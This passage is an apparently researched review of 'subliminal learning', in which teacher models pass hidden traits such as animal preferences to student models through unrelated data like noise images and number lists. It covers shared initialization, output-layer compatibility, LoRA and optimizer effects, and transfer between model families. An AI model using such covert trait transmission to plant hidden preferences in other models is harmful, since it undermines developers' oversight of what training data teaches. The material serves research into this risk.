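This argument is about what a student must have learned by the time it fits its targets, whereas the one-step theorem is about the direction in which the student starts to move. The student's weights need never come close to the teacher's. Unlike the theorem, the argument assumes that a student that matches the teacher on noise will also match it on digits. Brockers and colleagues expect this only if the student's network is about as flexible as the teacher's.

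A student that shares the teacher's hidden layers can partly make up for a different auxiliary layer. Its activations resemble the teacher's from the start, so fitting the teacher's outputs moves its auxiliary weights toward the teacher's. If the hidden layers differ too, training doesn't have this effect. The student can still fit its targets, but it learns a randomly rotated version of the teacher's representation, which its digit layer can't use.

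A mismatched digit layer can't recover, because it receives no training. Brockers and colleagues prove that a student with an independent random digit layer scores exactly 10% on average, however much its hidden layers have learned. Random initialization is equally likely to produce the same ten sets of weights in any order, so each image is equally likely to get any of the ten labels.

That average can hide a lot of learning. Suppose the hidden layers separated the digits perfectly but the random digit layer shuffled their labels. About a quarter of such students would get two or more labels right by luck and score at least 20%, while the rest would score 10% or 0%.

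Given this proof, the earlier failures do not show that the hidden layers have to match. The student that scored 9.52% for Li and colleagues had different random weights in every layer, including the digit layer, so a score near 10% was to be expected even if its hidden layers had learned everything the teacher's had. Li and colleagues also found that the push toward the right answers was close to zero, but this finding has the same limitation because they measured the push at the digit outputs. Neither result supports calling shared initialization "a strict prerequisite".

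### Re-randomizing one layer at a time

Brockers and colleagues tested this by giving students fresh random weights in some layers and the teacher's starting weights in the others. They used the usual network and varied the number of auxiliary outputs. Students trained for five rounds, each with 60,000 new noise images, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

| Layers with fresh random weights | Student's accuracy on digits |
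|---|---|
| None | Rises with the number of auxiliary outputs and approaches the teacher's |
| First hidden layer, second hidden layer or both | Lower, but well above chance with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary layer | Much lower |
| Digit layer | Chance, with any number of auxiliary outputs |

Trait transfer can occur even when the teacher and student have different hidden layers, which hold nearly all the weights. Sharing these layers still helps, especially when there are few auxiliary outputs.

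In the most favourable experiment, the student's hidden layers were both random, but the student had 500 auxiliary outputs and trained on a million new noise images in each of five rounds. The researchers also froze the teacher's digit layer and the student's auxiliary layer. Students averaged 96.82% and teachers 96.86%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Five hundred outputs are more than enough to determine 256 activations, so the student in that experiment was in effect copying the teacher's last hidden layer directly. This makes the result less mysterious, although it is still surprising that a network can learn this from noise and then apply it to handwriting. The setup is much closer to ordinary distillation than the original experiment was, in which the student could learn only a small part of the teacher's representation at a time from three outputs.

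The accuracy of students with a single auxiliary output peaked at 83%, then fell when the researchers added more noise images.

### Students with a different architecture

Brockers and colleagues tested whether the hidden layers can differ in design as well as in starting weights. They gave students the teacher's two output layers and changed everything before them. Students with one hidden layer fewer or one more still learned to recognize digits. A convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, also learned this from an ordinary network with nearly as many weights (337,684 against 337,620).

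The convolutional student's filters respond to patterns across neighbouring pixels, and noise that varies every pixel independently doesn't activate them reliably, so the researchers used smoother noise with random patches of light and dark. Accuracy in all these tests was above chance but far below the teacher's.

The theorem cannot explain these results, because the hidden layers of an ordinary network and a convolutional one have no corresponding weights. The results also show that transfer in the classifier does not require "the same architecture", which is one possible meaning of "the same model".

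When Brockers and colleagues varied the width of the student's first hidden layer from 8 to 4,096 units, students of roughly the teacher's size did best. Narrow students could not reproduce the teacher's outputs. Very wide ones also had a much larger error on the auxiliary outputs, which the researchers attributed to overfitting, meaning that the students fitted the particular noise images they trained on rather than the teacher's general behaviour. Since every batch contained new images, it's also possible that the wide students trained poorly.

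Transfer also weakened as the task got harder. On EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters, students with 50 auxiliary outputs lost accuracy much faster than their teachers as the number of classes rose from 2 to 47. This fits the argument about directions, since a student has to recover more directions to distinguish more characters.

### Damaging the output layers by degrees

The output layers of real models probably match only partly, so it matters how close the match has to be. Brockers and colleagues started from fully shared weights and added random noise to the student's auxiliary layer or digit layer before training. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise in either layer grew.

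For the auxiliary layer, they derived how much the noise reduces the alignment between the student's and teacher's weight changes at the start of training. Alignment here is the cosine between the two changes. If r is the size of the noise relative to the typical size of the auxiliary weights, then

alignment with noise ≈ alignment without noise / √(1 + r²)

Noise half as large as the weights would leave 89% of the alignment, and noise as large as the weights would leave 71%. The formula behind these figures assumes small noise and gives an upper limit. It matched the first hidden layer well, but alignment in the second fell faster than predicted. Adding more auxiliary outputs helps little, because each one is distorted too.

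The digit layer tolerates small errors better. The loss of accuracy grows with the square of the noise, so halving the mismatch cuts that loss to about a quarter. Accurate networks also tolerate more noise, since the output for the right digit is usually much larger than the others.

The same theory predicts the failure of very wide networks, in which students stopped learning even though they began as exact copies of their teachers. Each update to the auxiliary layer has a useful part, which keeps the layer aligned with the teacher's, and a random part. Over N noise images, the useful part grows in proportion to N and the random part in proportion to √(dN), where d is the width of the last hidden layer. When d is large enough, the random part outweighs the useful part and the auxiliary weights drift away from the teacher's.

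In the classifier, transfer can fail even when the networks share a starting point, and it can occur when their hidden layers differ. The outcome depends more on whether the output layers stay compatible, but not entirely, since accuracy still fell somewhat in the widest networks when the researchers froze both output layers.

### How much of the start is still shared

Output layers are part of the initialization, so these students did share some starting weights with their teachers. With ten auxiliary outputs, the two output layers contain about 5,100 of the network's 272,000 weights, or 2%. With 500 auxiliary outputs, as in the most favourable experiment, they contain a third of the weights.

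The experiments therefore show that far fewer starting weights have to match, but some still must. Brockers and colleagues prove that transfer still fails between two classifiers with independent random weights in every layer. They disagree with Li and colleagues mostly about whether "shared initialization" means sharing all of the starting weights or only the ones that transfer depends on.

### Matching behaviour instead of weights

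Cloud and colleagues found a way to get transfer without shared random weights. Brockers and colleagues call it behavioural cloning and report that Cloud and colleagues used it for transfer between architectures. The phrase "behaviourally matched" in the *Nature* abstract, reprinted in the DAIR.AI Academy's *Subliminal Learning*, probably refers to base models matched this way.

The procedure adds a step before the usual experiment. A student with its own random weights first trains to imitate the teacher's starting model, the network before it learned digits. It then trains on the auxiliary outputs of the finished teacher. The starting model can't recognise digits, so imitating it does not teach the student the task.

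Imitation probably works because it makes the student's outputs depend on one another as the teacher's do. A student that copies both the digit outputs and the auxiliary outputs over many images has to compute them from hidden features much like the teacher's. Its digit layer is then no longer random relative to the teacher, so the proof that a random digit layer scores 10% does not apply. The individual weights in the two networks can still be completely different.

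Agreement on a few outputs would not be enough. In the earlier example with two weights, the student outputs w₁ + w₂ and w₂ − w₁ both started at 0, matching the teacher's, but one student acquired the trait and the other acquired its opposite. The student's and teacher's outputs also have to respond to training in similar ways. Agreement across a wide range of inputs makes that more likely but does not guarantee it.

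The theorem's proof needs a shared initialization, but subliminal learning between behaviourally matched models shows that identical weights are not required. The abstract therefore gives a broader condition, that the base models be the same or behaviourally matched.

At least in the classifier, the ability passed to students with random hidden layers, so even that broader condition is not necessary. Two untrained networks with the same output layers but different hidden layers give different answers to the same image, so their behaviour does not match. The abstract's sentence may be meant only for language models. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues regard the mechanism as unclear and in need of further study.

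Models might also come to match unintentionally, because developers often train new models on the outputs of existing ones, which is a rough form of the same imitation step. No one knows whether this ever brings two language models close enough for a preference to pass through number lists.

### What would have to match in two language models

A language model has a single output layer for its whole vocabulary. Brockers and colleagues compare the output vectors for number tokens to the auxiliary layer, and those for animal names to the digit layer.

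Separately trained language models probably meet the digit-layer condition fairly easily. In an untrained classifier, any output could stand for 7, so two random networks will differ in which one does. After pretraining, any competent model's output for "owl" responds to contexts where "owl" is the right word. The student's vector for "owl" only has to work with the student's own hidden layers, so it doesn't have to match the teacher's.

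The auxiliary-layer condition is much harder to meet. Training on numbers has to change the student's hidden activations in a way that also favours owls, so its number vectors must be related to its owl vector as they are in the teacher. The vectors themselves can differ. If the student's output vectors were a rotated copy of the teacher's, then activations rotated in the same way would produce exactly the same logits:

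(Ru) · (Rz) = u · z

Here u is an output vector, z is the hidden activations and R is the rotation. A rotation also preserves the dot products between output vectors, such as u_owl · u_087. Zur and colleagues used these dot products to explain why certain numbers are associated with certain animals. In language models, compatible output layers would therefore have the same entangled tokens.

Separately trained models share part of this geometry. Brockers and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which models from the same family often had similar relative positions for their tokens, even when their hidden layers differed in width. Madl also found that separately trained models with the same tokenizer tend to have similar token neighbourhoods in their output layers. But the neighbours of a word like "eight" are mostly words of related meaning, such as "nine", which any model trained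 on human text should learn. The link between "owl" and "087" is weaker and isn't based on meaning, so two models could have the same neighbours for every common word and still differ in which numbers they link to owls.

Brockers and colleagues predict that if models in a family have compatible output layers, differences in their hidden layers will not stop a trait from passing between them. The Qwen2.5 family seems like a good test of this prediction, and the evidence so far is against it. As the table of training results in the previous section shows, training the family's other sizes on number lists from the cat-loving 7B teacher did not noticeably raise how often they named cats, although all the models share a tokenizer.

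That failure may have occurred because the output layers are not similar enough in the weak links that matter, or because the number lists contain too little information for a student with different hidden layers. The classifier results make the second explanation quite plausible. The students that equalled their teachers had five million noise images, each with exact values for 500 outputs, whereas a number list provides only one chosen token at a time.

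When a student does share the teacher's base model, matching a small part of the teacher's representation is evidently enough to transfer the trait. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students to match the cat-loving teacher's hidden state directly, but only on a random selection of its 3,584 coordinates. With 500 coordinates, students named cats in about 88% of answers, close to the teacher's 90%. The rate was still 50–63% with two to five coordinates, but only about 6% with one, compared with roughly 3% for an unbiased model.

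That experiment would not work directly with a student from another base model, because coordinate 100 in one model does not correspond to coordinate 100 in another. In the classifier, the shared auxiliary layer solves this problem by giving both networks a common set of directions. Two language models share at most a vocabulary, and only part of one if their tokenizers differ. For their soft-label tests across model families, Tang and colleagues computed the loss only over the token IDs that stand for the same token in both models.

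This view could be tested directly by pretraining two small language models with the same frozen output layer but different random hidden layers, then making a teacher from one and a student from the other. If the view is right, a preference should pass through number lists more readily between these models than between two models that also have different output layers.

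## Whether the theorem describes how language models are trained

The one-step theorem covers plain gradient descent on all of a network's weights, but most language-model experiments train differently. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* uses a typical setup, with LoRA at rank 8, a variant of the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of 0.0002 and three passes through the data. If traits transferred only under setups like this, the theorem would explain little about why a shared base model matters for language models.

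### What LoRA and Adam do to the derivation

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square. Leaving out a small constant, each step changes the weight by

−η m / √v

A weight with large gradients therefore moves about as far as one with tiny gradients. The student's step no longer follows the gradient, and its inner product with the teacher's step can be negative.

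In the earlier network with two weights, the student trains on the output w₁ + w₂. Suppose the teacher's weights moved by (0.2, −0.1), which raised that output by 0.1. Plain gradient descent can match the new output exactly by moving the student's weights by (0.05, 0.05), and the inner product of the teacher's and student's changes is then 0.005. An optimizer that moved w₂ ten times as far as w₁ would also match the output exactly, but it would move the weights by about (0.009, 0.091), and the inner product would be about −0.007.

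The guarantee returns if the teacher's optimizer scaled the weights in the same way, although this is not part of the published proof. Let C be a table with each weight's scale on its diagonal. The teacher's change is then D = −εC∇L and the student's step is S = aCJᵀJD, so

change in L ≈ ∇L · S = −(a/ε)|JD|²

as before. LoRA fits the same pattern on its first step. Because B starts at zero, only B changes, and the effect on the full weight matrix is the ordinary gradient multiplied by AᵀA, which takes the place of C. If teacher and student start with different random values of A, the inner product is still positive on average over such draws, but not for every draw.

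In practice, the teacher's and student's scales differ because Adam computes them from gradients and the two models train on different data. The pull toward the teacher remains under LoRA and Adam, but the theorem no longer guarantees its sign.

### The case that the effect depends on the recipe

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number lists at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and transfer rose and then fell as rank increased. Students of a cat-loving teacher named cats in 39.0% of answers at rank 8 but 1.2% at rank 256. For eagles, transfer was strongest at rank 128, where students named eagles in 71.9% of answers. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, transferred no preference.

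Transfer also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt says it is Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud, and students normally see it in training and testing. At rank 32, students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt, 19.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT and 12.9% with no prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Even the 12.9% may not be transfer, since the rate without a prompt stayed between 10.7% and 13.1% at every rank. Switching on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, while switching them on everywhere else produced very little.

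This seriously limits how far a transferred preference spreads, but it doesn't conflict with the theorem. A gradient step changes a weight matrix in proportion to the activations passing through it, so the change has the most effect when similar activations recur. A request for numbers and a question about animals share little besides the default prompt. The theorem guarantees only that the teacher's loss will not rise, and a loss measured under one prompt may have little to do with behaviour under another.

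Blank and colleagues reported that transfer also depends on the optimizer. In Qwen, Llama and OLMo, neither full fine-tuning nor plain gradient descent passed on a preference. They attributed the failure of plain gradient descent to a small share of the LoRA weights, whose gradients were so large that they outweighed the smaller update along the teacher's steering vector at each step. Adam, by contrast, shrinks the updates to those weights.

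One of their tests makes this a weaker objection to the theorem. They froze the 10% of LoRA weights with the largest gradients and trained the rest with a single learning rate, and the preference still transferred. This is close to plain gradient descent on 90% of those weights, so transfer doesn't seem to need a different learning rule. Adam's scaling seems to help mainly by limiting the effect of a few very large gradients.

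### Tuning the learning rate and adding data

Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0002, for every rank, which puts low ranks at a disadvantage. In their setup the LoRA addition is a sum of r terms, where r is the rank, and Adam changes each trained weight by a similar amount per step, so a lower-rank student changes less per step. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reproduced the inverted U at the shared rate, then tuned the rate separately for each rank. With tuned rates, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased.

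The right half came from a shortage of data. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, a rank-1 LoRA student named cats 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, students at every rank the researchers tested acquired a strong preference for cats, as did fully fine-tuned students. For dogs, full fine-tuning needed a million lists. Transfer therefore doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

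Training for more steps on the same lists worked less well than adding different ones. After 40 passes through 10,000 lists, high-rank students still named cats less often than students that had made two passes through 25,800. At rank 8 and about 4,500 steps, plain gradient descent transferred the preference with 100,000 different lists but not with 10,000 lists repeated thirty times, while Adam transferred it even with the repeated lists. Plain gradient descent also needed a learning rate of 3, which is 15,000 times Adam's. Blank and colleagues used 10,000 examples, so having too few different examples may also explain their failure.

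The need for different lists fits the theorem reasonably well. The tokens in a list provide only a noisy estimate of the gradient that the teacher's full probabilities would give. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of different lists, so going from 10,000 to a million cuts it to a tenth. Repeating the same list doesn't reduce the noise. A student with more trainable weights can also memorise more of it.

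The weight changes of a fully fine-tuned student also support this. After training on a million lists, the student named owls in 86% of answers. The researchers then kept only the eight largest directions of change in each weight matrix, which made up about 3% of the change's squared size, and the model named owls 19% of the time. When they scaled those directions up to the size of the whole change, the figure returned to 86%. This was a single training run, but the result resembles that of the digit classifier, where a weak, steady push accumulated among much larger changes unrelated to digits.

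A stronger signal reduces the need for data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also tested teachers with a steering vector instead of a prompt. With these teachers, full fine-tuning on 10,000 lists was enough to pass on the preference for all three animals tested, and the LoRA rank made no difference. In the theorem's terms, the vector presumably shifts the teacher's outputs further than a prompt does, and the pull grows with the square of that shift.

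The researchers chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer, after excluding students that no longer wrote sensibly. When they instead chose the rate at which students best predicted unseen number lists, preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank. The results therefore establish that transfer can happen in these settings, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would happen to a developer who tuned for something else.

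### Plain gradient descent on all the weights

None of these successes met both of the theorem's conditions, plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning. The experiments with plain gradient descent used LoRA, and those with full fine-tuning used Adam. Tang and colleagues tested both conditions together in Pythia-160M. They fine-tuned one teacher to prefer dogs and another to prefer lions, then trained students for 20 passes through 10,000 number lists. They tried a range of learning rates and gave every student a control.

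Plain gradient descent on all the weights passed on both preferences, although more weakly than LoRA, especially for lions. Adam on all the weights passed on neither preference at any of eight learning rates. With LoRA, plain gradient descent did at least as well as Adam, using a learning rate several hundred times larger.

This is the closest match to the theorem in a language model. Training changed the teacher's weights, which a system prompt does not do, and each teacher took only about six training steps from the shared starting weights. The researchers capped the size of the student's gradients, but this kind of cap shortens the whole step without changing its direction.

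The student's side is a much worse match, because the theorem applies near the student's starting weights and training moved the student far from them. The students trained for 25,000 steps (twenty passes in batches of eight), which damaged the model. Students that acquired a preference became worse at predicting ordinary text by roughly 1 to 4 nats, meaning they gave the correct next token about 3 to 55 times less probability. One of the five dog students trained on all weights at the best learning rate predicted text no better than a model based only on how common each token is. Damage alone doesn't produce the preference, since training with Adam at one learning rate did at least as much damage without any transfer.

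| Weights trained | Optimizer | A preference passed | No preference passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Adam | Most published experiments | Some animals and ranks |
| LoRA | Plain gradient descent | Nief and colleagues; Tang and colleagues; *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, with 100,000 lists | Blank and colleagues; *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, with 10,000 lists |
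| All | Adam | *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, with 500,000 lists or more | Nief, Blank and Tang and their colleagues, with 10,000 examples |
| All | Plain gradient descent | Tang and colleagues | Blank and colleagues |

Nief and colleagues found that plain gradient descent worked about as well as Adam in Qwen with only 10,000 examples, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result with the same settings. Still, every combination in the table has produced subliminal learning in at least one experiment, so subliminal learning requires neither LoRA nor Adam.

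### What a failed transfer can mean

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports that several animal preferences passed between copies of Qwen after failing to do so in earlier studies. A preference for dolphins, which had failed to pass for Nief and colleagues, passed at low ranks with a tuned learning rate. Preferences for rabbits and frogs passed in one run each, despite the weak steering vectors that Blank and colleagues had blamed for their earlier failure. A preference for kangaroos, which had failed to pass for Cloud and colleagues, passed in both runs. Some of these preferences appeared only within a narrow range of learning rates, and a preference for leopards still did not pass reliably.

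Restricting the student's changes can also either increase or reduce transfer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists never named cats, but with a penalty on large weights it named them about 80% of the time. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced transfer with liminal training, the defence that had little lasting effect in the digit classifier.

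When the student is tested also matters. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* tracked trait probabilities throughout fine-tuning in models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The probabilities often jumped and then fell back, so a test of the finished student could miss the increase. Blank and colleagues found that a liking for peacocks had not transferred after two rounds of training but had after ten.

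Failures to transfer a trait between different base models also need cautious interpretation. A Qwen student fully fine-tuned on 10,000 lists from a Qwen teacher shows no more transfer than a student with an unrelated base model. The best learning rate may also differ between an unrelated student and a copy of the teacher, and a weaker effect would take more data to detect.

Blank and colleagues saw a 66-point rise in a copy of the cat-loving teacher but not in other sizes of Qwen. The settings do not explain this result. Even if better settings would have produced some transfer in the other sizes, sharing a base model made a very large difference in this experiment.

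### An experiment that would settle more of it

Blank and colleagues measured the push toward the teacher's trait only in the untrained model. Kitkana and Arora measured it throughout training, but in the digit classifier. Measuring it throughout a language model's training would show whether the push is present from the first step, as the theorem requires, and whether it lasts. Pythia-160M would be a good choice for this experiment, with a fine-tuned teacher, plain gradient descent on all the weights, and a control student whose measurements are subtracted from the main student's.

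Researchers would learn more by comparing the student with a second student whose Jacobian they hold fixed at its starting value. The theorem's argument applies to the second student at every step, because its outputs depend on its weights in the same way throughout. Adding up the first student's alignment over the run would not be enough, because if the steps are small, the total has to equal the fall in that student's loss on the trait, whatever caused the fall.

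If this second student acquired most of the ordinary student's preference, the theorem would explain most of the effect in that model. If it acquired little, the ordinary student's preference would have to come from changes in the Jacobian during training, which the theorem does not cover. Repeating the comparison with LoRA and Adam, using the actual weight updates in place of the gradients, would show whether the same result holds for the way most researchers train their students.

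## Whether number sequences carry traits between different base models after all

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported that preferences do pass through number lists between different base models, though usually much more weakly than within one. They trained more than 65,000 students whose base model differed from their teacher's. Most did no better than the best control student, but far more beat every control than chance can explain, even when the two models shared neither random starting weights nor training text.

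### How the researchers detected weak transfer

The main models were Pythia-160M and its variants, the larger Pythia-410M, and a set of OLMo models with about a billion weights. To make a teacher, the researchers briefly fine-tuned a model on 50 sentence openings about favourite animals, all completed with the same animal. The Pythia teachers preferred dogs, cats, lions or pigs, and the OLMo teachers preferred elephants. Each teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers, and students trained on 10,000 of these continuations.

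For most pairs of base models, the researchers used ten teachers and trained students of each teacher with at least 30 combinations of training settings. For every combination, they also trained a control student on numbers generated by the teacher's base model.

They counted a student as a sign of transfer only if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student for that pair of models, including controls trained with other settings. To find out how often students would pass this test by luck, they shuffled the labels "student" and "control" 20,000 times among students trained with the same settings. For Pythia models that differed in both random weights and data order, only 5% of the shuffles produced more than 586 passes. The actual number was 5,010 out of 26,879.

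The gains in the table are in percentage points over the matching control student, and they cover only the students that passed.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
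| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same random weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different random weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The medians overstate the typical effect because they leave out the students that failed the test. When two Pythia models differed in both respects, four in five students failed, and half of the rest gained less than a percentage point. Still, the untrained 160M models gave these animals probabilities of only about 0.1% to 1.2%, so even a gain of 0.8 percentage points can double a preference.

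The pooled results also hide differences between animals. In the same group of Pythia models, 14% of the students of dog teachers passed, with a median gain of 5.6 points, compared with 19% of the students of cat teachers, with a median gain of 0.9 points. For lions, when the models had different random weights but the same data order, the number of passes was within the range expected by chance.

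Tang and colleagues checked whether training on another model's numbers makes a student more likely to name animals in general, using the dog preference, where cross-model transfer was large enough to measure. The probability of "dog" rose by an average of 4.2 points in Pythia-160M students, while none of the probabilities for the nine other animals they scored rose by more than 0.1 points.

### How much a common origin helps

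In Pythia, sharing random starting weights helps transfer. For dogs, students whose base model shared the teacher's starting weights but not its data order gained on average 6.8 points more than students whose base model shared neither. Sharing only the data order gave no such advantage.

A student that started as a copy of the teacher's base model gained about 45 points more than a student that shared neither the base model nor its random start. Sharing only the random start produced about 15% of that advantage.

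Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia-160M from the same random weights, on the same text in the same order and with the same version of the training software, but on 8 processors instead of 32. This change causes tiny numerical differences that build up during training. Transfer between the retrained model and the original was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders. Much of the effect can therefore disappear even when two models share an architecture, initial weights and training data, so the finished weights are the best candidate for what matters most.

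The OLMo results don't show the same benefit from a common random start as the Pythia results. When the training text differed, students did about equally well whether or not the initial random weights matched. But the Pythia models with matching random weights had read the same documents in a different order, whereas the OLMo models had read different collections of text. Different text may drive two models further apart and erase any benefit from the common start. The OLMo experiments also involved few pairs, so they could have missed a small benefit.

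Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M have different numbers of layers and cannot share starting weights, yet dog preferences passed between them in both directions. They also passed in both directions between Pythia-160M and OLMo, which differ in architecture, size and training text, although their tokenizers are similar. Some transfer can therefore occur without shared starting weights, architecture, size or training text. This doesn't contradict the one-step theorem, which covers only students that share the teacher's starting weights.

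### Why soft-label results are weaker evidence

Preferences transferred between models more reliably when Tang and colleagues used soft-label distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's next-token probabilities. They trained these teachers on about 8,000 synthetic documents that treated one animal, most often the bear, as everyone's favourite. Control students learned from a placebo teacher fine-tuned on similar documents without animals.

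Among the Pythia-160M models, every student ended with a stronger preference than its control. The researchers then tried 30 pairs of models that differed in size or family, such as Pythia with OLMo and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of them. In the other four, the teacher was a Pythia model with at least a billion weights and the student was a Pythia-160M model.

But sharing the teacher's base model gave students no consistent advantage. In 13 of the 30 pairs, a teacher from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model. This suggests that the signal is different from the kind that depends on a shared base model. The soft-label targets include the teacher's probability for the word "bear", and any model with that word in its vocabulary can learn from it directly. After fine-tuning, words related to the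 target animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as before.

To see how much transfer depended on such words, the researchers used a variant that included only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, and excluded 43 tokens that spell the names of common animals from the training loss. Transfer fell sharply but did not disappear when the teacher and student were both made from Pythia-160M. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

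The researchers ran this removal test on only one mixed pair, and with a shortened list of tokens, so it doesn't prove that the other mixed pairs relied on animal names, though it makes that the most likely explanation. The effect that remained within Pythia-160M may also have come from other words related to bears, since the researchers could not rule out that some stayed in the loss. The number lists are therefore better evidence on whether a trait can cross through unrelated data, even though their effects are smaller.

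### Good teachers and good students

Swapping which model is the teacher and which is the student can change the result considerably. Three Pythia models that differed from Pythia-160M in random weights and data order all passed a preference for dogs to Pythia-160M more strongly than to each other. Among the OLMo models, the one trained on the web collection C4 was a comparatively strong teacher, and the one trained on the Dolma collection was a comparatively strong student. These patterns varied with the animal, so they are tendencies rather than fixed properties of a model.

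Tang and colleagues tracked the two abilities through pretraining. At early checkpoints, fine-tuning gave Pythia teachers an almost perfect preference, but their students acquired little of it. Transfer rose sharply only late in pretraining, at a point that varied by model. Teachers made from Pythia-160M's checkpoint at 85,000 steps had more effect on students made from later checkpoints than on students made from that same checkpoint. The soft-label experiments showed a similar pattern much earlier in training. Teachers from step 2,000 influenced later students, but later teachers had almost no effect on a student from step 2,000.

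A student can therefore fail to learn from a teacher with its own base model and still learn from a teacher with a different one. This happened with a second retrained version of Pythia-160M, made with newer software that lowered the learning rate on a different schedule. Students made from this model acquired the teacher's dog preference early but lost most of it later in training. Students made from the original Pythia-160M, trained on the same lists, kept gaining and overtook them, as did a student made from the other retrained copy. But in 70 of 72 comparisons in Pythia and all 15 in OLMo, students with the teacher's own base model stayed ahead throughout training. Both exceptions involved models that shared the teacher's initial random weights and data order.

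A forum post, *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, describes a similar pattern in five versions of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. Teachers steered toward writing about entertainment chose the preferred answer in pairs of ordinary answers, and students then trained on those choices. Students with the teacher's seed had no clear advantage, and two of the five models accounted for most of the successful teaching and learning. This is independent evidence that some models make better teachers or students than others trained the same way. It is not evidence that number lists carry traits between models, because answers written in English can carry ordinary hints.

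### What a different model might find in the numbers

The frequencies of particular numbers might be a signal that two models could share. As an earlier section described, lists redrawn at random from the teacher's number frequencies preserved much of the transfer within small Pythia models but less within OLMo models.

Tang and colleagues also reassigned each number's frequency to another number with the same digit count, which kept the shape of the frequency distribution. In five of six comparisons, transfer fell nearly to the control level. A student evidently responds to which numbers are common, not just to the shape of the distribution.

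This seems to conflict with work on larger chat models. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues considered the rival hypothesis that specific numbers encode the trait. If that were right, shuffling the numbers should not have weakened the transfer, but Tang and colleagues note that shuffling sharply reduced it in both Qwen and Gemma. Schrodi and colleagues instead attribute the transfer to divergence tokens, which they found at roughly 5–18% of positions.

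Part of the difference may come from how Tang and colleagues made their teachers. Every fine-tuning example ended straight after the animal's name, which probably taught the teachers to stop early on other prompts too. In the main frequency tests on finished Pythia models, the teachers wrote barely more than one number per list, so redrawing the numbers had hardly any order to destroy. The redrawn lists contained about ten numbers, which gave the student many more samples of the teacher's frequencies. For the dog preference in Pythia-160M, lists of ten redrawn numbers kept 62% of the transfer, while lists with a single redrawn number kept only 29%.

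List length cannot fully explain this, because the strong OLMo teachers also tended to write one number, and their redrawn lists still kept little of the signal. Redrawing a one-number list mainly breaks the link between the number and the prompt, so much of the signal in OLMo probably lies in which number the teacher writes after which prompt.

Number frequencies could carry a trait between unrelated models if some links between numbers and animals come from human writing. Hypothetically, a model that likes dogs might write 101 slightly more often because of *One Hundred and One Dalmatians*, and a different model trained on English text could make the same connection. The number filter in these experiments checked only the format, so it would have let 101 through. But Tang and colleagues tested frequencies only within a model and between checkpoints of one model, so it is still unclear whether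 frequencies explain the weak transfer between different models.

Ordinary associations probably don't fully explain the transfer in Pythia. All the sister models were trained on the same documents and should have learned much the same associations, yet preferences transferred more strongly between those that started from the same random weights. Larger models also show some evidence of model-specific signals. Schrodi and colleagues found that mixing number lists from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher with the same preference usually suppressed transfer. If both teachers had expressed the preference through the same numbers, mixing their lists should not have weakened transfer much.

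### From Qwen to Llama

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, published in November 2026, describes a test with larger chat models from different companies. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B write a million number lists while prompted to love cats. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B student and a Qwen student on the same lists, with several LoRA settings. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent.

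The Llama result is small, but it isn't a sampling accident. Before training, Llama named cats in none of 1,000 answers, so its true rate was probably no higher than about 0.3%. The researchers ran each setting only once with the million lists, but runs on 200,000 of them, with two seeds for each student, showed the same gap between Qwen and Llama. Llama and Qwen split numbers into tokens differently, so a token mismatch doesn't completely block transfer.

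The experiment lacks a control in which a Llama student is trained on a million lists from a Qwen model without the cat prompt. Training on another model's numbers makes a student more like that model in many ways unrelated to the trait, and this alone might change its answers about animals. Qwen occasionally names cats even without a prompt, and some of that tendency could in principle transfer to Llama. The result shows that Qwen's numbers changed Llama's answers, but it is weaker evidence that the cat prompt was responsible.

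Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found a few cases of modest transfer through number sequences between Gemma and Qwen. These cases and the Llama result make it less likely that cross-model transfer occurs only in very small models.

### How far to trust the positive results

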